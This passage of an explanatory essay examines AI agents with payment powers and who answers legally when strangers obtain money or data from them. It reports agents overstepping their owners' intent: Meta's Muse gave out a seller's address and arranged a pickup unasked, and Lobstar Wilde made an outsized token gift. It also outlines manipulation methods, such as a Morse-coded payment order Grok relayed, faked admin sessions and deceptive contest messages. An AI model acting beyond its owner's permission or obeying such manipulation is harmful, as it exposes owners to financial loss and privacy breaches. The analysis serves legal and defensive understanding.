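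The scheme can't check rules that need interpretation, such as Hua and colleagues' example of never sending money to people the user doesn't like. It could check the recipient and the amount against whatever the provider had promised, but not whether a gift for an uncle with tetanus was within Pash's instruction to have fun, or whether Grok's owner wanted a translated payment order carried out. When an agent pays by running a general command on its computer, a promise can require the user's approval of the exact command, but the record may not show what the command did.

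Hua and colleagues want the insurance to pay even when a user deliberately tricks the agent, because the agent should have kept its promise anyway. This would be dangerous on an open platform if every stranger counted as a user. A thief could persuade the agent to send them money and then claim compensation from the deposit for the broken promise. The contract pays only once per promise in each session, but the thief could repeat the trick in new sessions until the deposit ran out. If an agent talks to the public, only its owner should be registered to claim.

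A promise to compensate losses from a deposit wouldn't have helped much in the known cases. The teams behind Freysa, Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT ran their own agents, so they would have been claiming from their own deposits. Bankr served other people's wallets and could have made such a promise, but nobody at xAI was managing Grok's wallet, so it is unclear who would have filed the claim.

### Personal agents launched in autumn 2026

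Personal agents from OpenAI and Meta also act while their owners are busy, and some deal with strangers. OpenAI's always-on agents, called Dots, now pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched first for US ChatGPT Pro subscribers. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a process in which the user first reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. If a stranger's message persuaded a Dot to buy something, the user would still have to approve it. Users also keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, which cryptocurrency payments normally lack.

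This protection may loosen. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases completely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A Dot would then rely on caps like Bankr's, and a stranger who fooled it could spend up to the limit without the user seeing a request. Some businesses have chosen stricter controls. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets.

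The wallet's check covers payments, but a Dot also works in other apps that its user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. It is unclear how a Dot weighs a request in a stranger's email against its user's instructions. It is also unclear whether the separate check is another model or a fixed rule, which would be harder to bypass with a persuasive message.

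An incident with Meta's agent, Muse, shows how much a stranger can obtain without any payment from the owner. In late September 2026, Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had let Muse answer messages there. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb knowing that anyone was coming.

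The seller, Robb, was out, although Muse's reply had suggested otherwise, and the buyer left after about 20 minutes. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had expected Muse to ask for approval again before a visit. Meta was investigating the case, and Sood notes that Muse may have stayed within the permission it already had. The buyer seems to have been an ordinary customer who didn't try to trick Muse. It's unclear how Muse approves purchases, but a spending cap or a Face ID check on payments wouldn't have kept the address private. Muse would have needed a rule to ask Robb before giving the address to anyone.

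## Whether the recipient may keep the money and who answers for the agent

Once an agent has paid a stranger, the owner may want the money back. Freysa's first winner kept the prize. Most of the value taken from Grok's wallet in May 2026 was returned, and Bankr left the other 20% for the token's community to discuss. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them all. No court decided any of these cases, and none appears to have ruled on whether someone may keep money that they talked an AI agent into sending. Lawyers would have to argue from older rules, which differ between countries.

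### Prizes and gifts

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers contracts made by "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The text in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A person can also form a contract with a program, for instance by doing something they are free to refuse and know will make the program complete the deal.

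An owner therefore can't get out of a contract just because no human approved it, but section 14 doesn't make every payment a contract. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, the ordinary law that applies determines the contract's terms, and in common-law countries a contract usually requires each side to give something in exchange.

The Freysa prize fits these rules easily, because p0pular.eth paid the fee and did what the published terms required. The winning message deceived only the model, and the developers had invited players to deceive it.

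Neither of the other two payments was an exchange. Lobstar Wilde's recipient gave nothing for the tokens, so they were a gift, and whoever took the DRB from Grok's wallet had no deal with xAI. This helps anyone trying to recover the money, because a valid contract would usually block their claim.

### Money sent by mistake

The claim would normally be for unjust enrichment. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020), in *Quoine v B2C2*, lists three requirements: the defendant received a benefit, it came at the claimant's expense, and something made it unjust, such as a mistake. The judgment also describes a 2018 Canadian case that resembles an agent's error. The company Copytrack meant to send an investor its own tokens but sent much more valuable ether instead. The investor passed the ether on to others, and the court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover about C$400,000 worth of it.

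Nik Pash, Lobstar Wilde's owner, would have a harder time showing who made the mistake. By his account, the model confused an old gift with a new purchase, but the law has no settled way to treat a model's confusion as a person's. Pash was also mistaken, since he expected the agent to keep giving away a few hundred dollars at a time. A court might accept his mistake as enough, or it might decide that someone who gives a program a wallet and tells it to do whatever it wants has accepted the risk of unexpected gifts.

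The parties would also dispute how much the recipient must repay. Many common-law courts reduce the claim if a recipient acted in good faith and no longer has the full benefit. The tokens were worth $441,000 on paper but reportedly sold for around $40,000, so an honest recipient could argue for repaying no more than the sale proceeds. Someone who knew about the mistake before selling couldn't use this defence.

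### Whose knowledge counts

*Quoine v B2C2* is the leading judgment on what "knowing about a mistake" means when programs do the trading. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from elsewhere. Orders on the exchange dwindled over six days. Around midnight on 19 April, Quoine's software flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral and began selling their bitcoin at the best price available.

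The only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program quoted 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04, so B2C2 sold its ether for roughly 250 times that. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges sided with B2C2. Nobody had known about the trades as they happened, but both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken party would accept it, and in order to profit from that mistake. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to protect the firm in freak conditions. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract, and so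 couldn't void the contract at common law.

Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because the mistake was easy to correct and nobody else's interests prevented it. Any human who saw the trades would have known that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's test fits language models poorly. Pash never wrote a rule that led to a gift of 52 million tokens, so a court couldn't infer his intentions from the payment. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem for systems that run without human involvement.

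The recipient's knowledge should be easier to establish than B2C2's, because a stranger who writes to an agent is a person who chooses the words and sees what arrives. Singapore's courts had already dealt with human buyers in 2005, in the *Digilandmall* case, after a web shop offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854. The contracts were void because the buyers knew that the price was an error, even though the shop was open to everyone and its software accepted orders automatically.

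On this approach, the person who took Grok's tokens has a weak case, because hiding a payment order in Morse code and deleting the account within minutes suggests they did not honestly believe the wallet's owner had agreed. The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens could point out that the agent was publicly giving money to people who begged for it. The size of the gift is harder to explain, although someone who receives millions of units of a joke token may not realise at first that they are worth anything.

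### "The system allowed it"

A recipient could also argue that the agent was open to the public and did only what its software permitted. Supporters call this idea "code is law". It has rarely succeeded in court, but it did in the case of Avraham Eisenberg. In October 2022, Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of a token on Mango Markets, an automated lending and trading platform. He then used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency.

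A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He overturned the first two because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which doesn't settle whether the trading was lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Eisenberg had told no lie. As DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains, Mango had no terms of service, the judge found no evidence that borrowers had to repay, and the software measured the collateral's value itself.

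Prosecutors argue in their appeal brief of 22 December 2025 that "borrow" implies repayment, that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest, and that fraud doesn't depend on a written contract. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, which people can change or pause. There seems to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

Other defendants already rely on the acquittal. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports on a hearing for two brothers accused of luring automated trading bots with bait transactions. Prosecutors said that switching from a purchase to a sale was deceptive. The lawyer for one brother, James Peraire-Bueno, answered that the bait contained no promise about the order of the transactions, and cited Eisenberg.

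If the acquittal stands, it will help people who simply ask an agent for money more than people who lie to it, because those who only ask may have said nothing false. Faking an administrator's session or giving a false description of a tool is a lie, and outside a contest it would look much more like ordinary fraud. A defendant might argue that a machine can't be deceived, but England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to one. The order that Grok translated falls between these cases. It stated no false fact, but Grok relayed it, which made a stranger's request look like the account holder's.

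An acquittal also wouldn't decide who keeps the money, because a civil claim for a mistaken payment doesn't require a lie by the recipient or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Eisenberg's case also shows that a settlement may not end the matter. He returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million as a "bounty" after Mango's token holders voted not to seek criminal charges. US authorities arrested him two months later, and the company behind Mango sued for the rest. If the DRB community let the attacker keep the last 20%, that wouldn't bind prosecutors, and it might not bind xAI, whose claim to the wallet is at least as good as the community's.

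### The owner's responsibility for what an agent says

An agent can also cost other people money. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

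The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive because a program has no money of its own to pay damages. An agent's wallet doesn't change this, because the law would treat the wallet's contents as someone else's property.

A recipient might cite *Moffatt* to argue that owners who answer for what their agents say should also honour what their agents give. That argument would be stronger for a bystander, such as a seller who ships goods because an agent agreed to buy them, than for someone who manipulates an agent into announcing a payment. Moffatt had asked an honest question and reasonably believed the answer, and the manipulator hasn't relied on the agent in that way.

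### A wallet the account holder never requested

Responsibility is much less clear for Grok, because xAI had never asked for the wallet that Bankr created.

Section 9 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, which can include the act of their electronic agent. Bankr could argue that Grok is xAI's electronic agent, so the payment order was xAI's. But section 5 limits the law to parties that have agreed to deal with each other electronically. Courts can infer agreement from conduct, and xAI let Grok keep posting after Grok's token launches made the news. However, Bankr announced in March 2025 that it would ignore Grok, which gave xAI little reason to intervene.

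It isn't certain that xAI owned the tokens. A gift normally has to be accepted, though courts often presume that people accept valuable things until they refuse them. If xAI was the owner, it had the best claim against the attacker but perhaps the least interest in pursuing it. Members of the DRB community cared much more, but they didn't own the tokens in Grok's wallet. Those who sold their own tokens during the crash would have to sue over a fall in price, and courts are generally reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger.

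Bankr looks like a more natural defendant than xAI. It created the wallet, chose to treat Grok's replies as orders, knew the danger and then lost the block that guarded against it. Bankr would argue that it held no keys and that the attacker caused the loss. Companies often limit their liability to customers in their terms of service, but Bankr's terms probably would not bind xAI, which never signed up.

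The Singapore Court of Appeal's ruling in *Quoine* gives wallet services some protection. The court held that the exchange didn't hold customers' bitcoin on trust merely because it recorded their balances separately from its own assets. The exchange pooled the coins and owed customers their balances as a debt, much as a bank owes its depositors. Bankr gives each user a separate wallet, so a court could see its position differently. Quoine still lost, because it had reversed trades that its own terms called irreversible. A service that takes tokens back from a suspected thief without a clear right to do so could end up owing that person money.

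### Collecting from an address without a name

Even a strong claim is of little use if nobody can find the recipient. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives AI agents ways to cause harm that ordinary money doesn't, and they group these under three headings. *Autonomy* means no institution can reliably stop or undo what an agent does on a blockchain. *Anonymity* means investigators may be unable to connect the activity to a particular agent. *Automaticity* means a smart contract can pay accomplices as soon as they do a job, so they don't have to trust whoever hired them. In their main example, an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme that nobody can delete.

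The losses to strangers support the first point best, since nobody could reverse the LOBSTAR and DRB transfers. Anonymity mattered because it was unclear who had received the money, although everyone knew which agent had paid. Marino and Juels emphasise a different role for anonymity. None of the known losses involved automatic payments to accomplices.

Recipients may also not be fully anonymous. BeInCrypto reports that the person who took Grok's tokens used an address with a readable name, and the DRB community says it identified the person. Marino and Juels acknowledge that public ledgers can expose people, as can exchanges that check their customers' identities. A more careful thief could choose an exchange with lax checks or use a mixer, which combines many people's coins to hide where each came from.

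Courts can help once there is someone to sue. The Canadian order for Copytrack had a named defendant, as did a 2018 English High Court order that barred the removal of specific holdings of bitcoin and ether. A court order can't rewrite the ledger, so it works only if someone who controls the coins obeys it or has other assets to seize. For a loss of $40,000, an international search and lawsuit could easily cost more than they recover.

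Marino and Juels suggest research into reversible blockchain transactions, which could spare an owner the search. Somebody would still have to decide which payments to reverse. In *Quoine*, five judges with a full trial record disagreed on that question, even though both programs had worked exactly as programmed.
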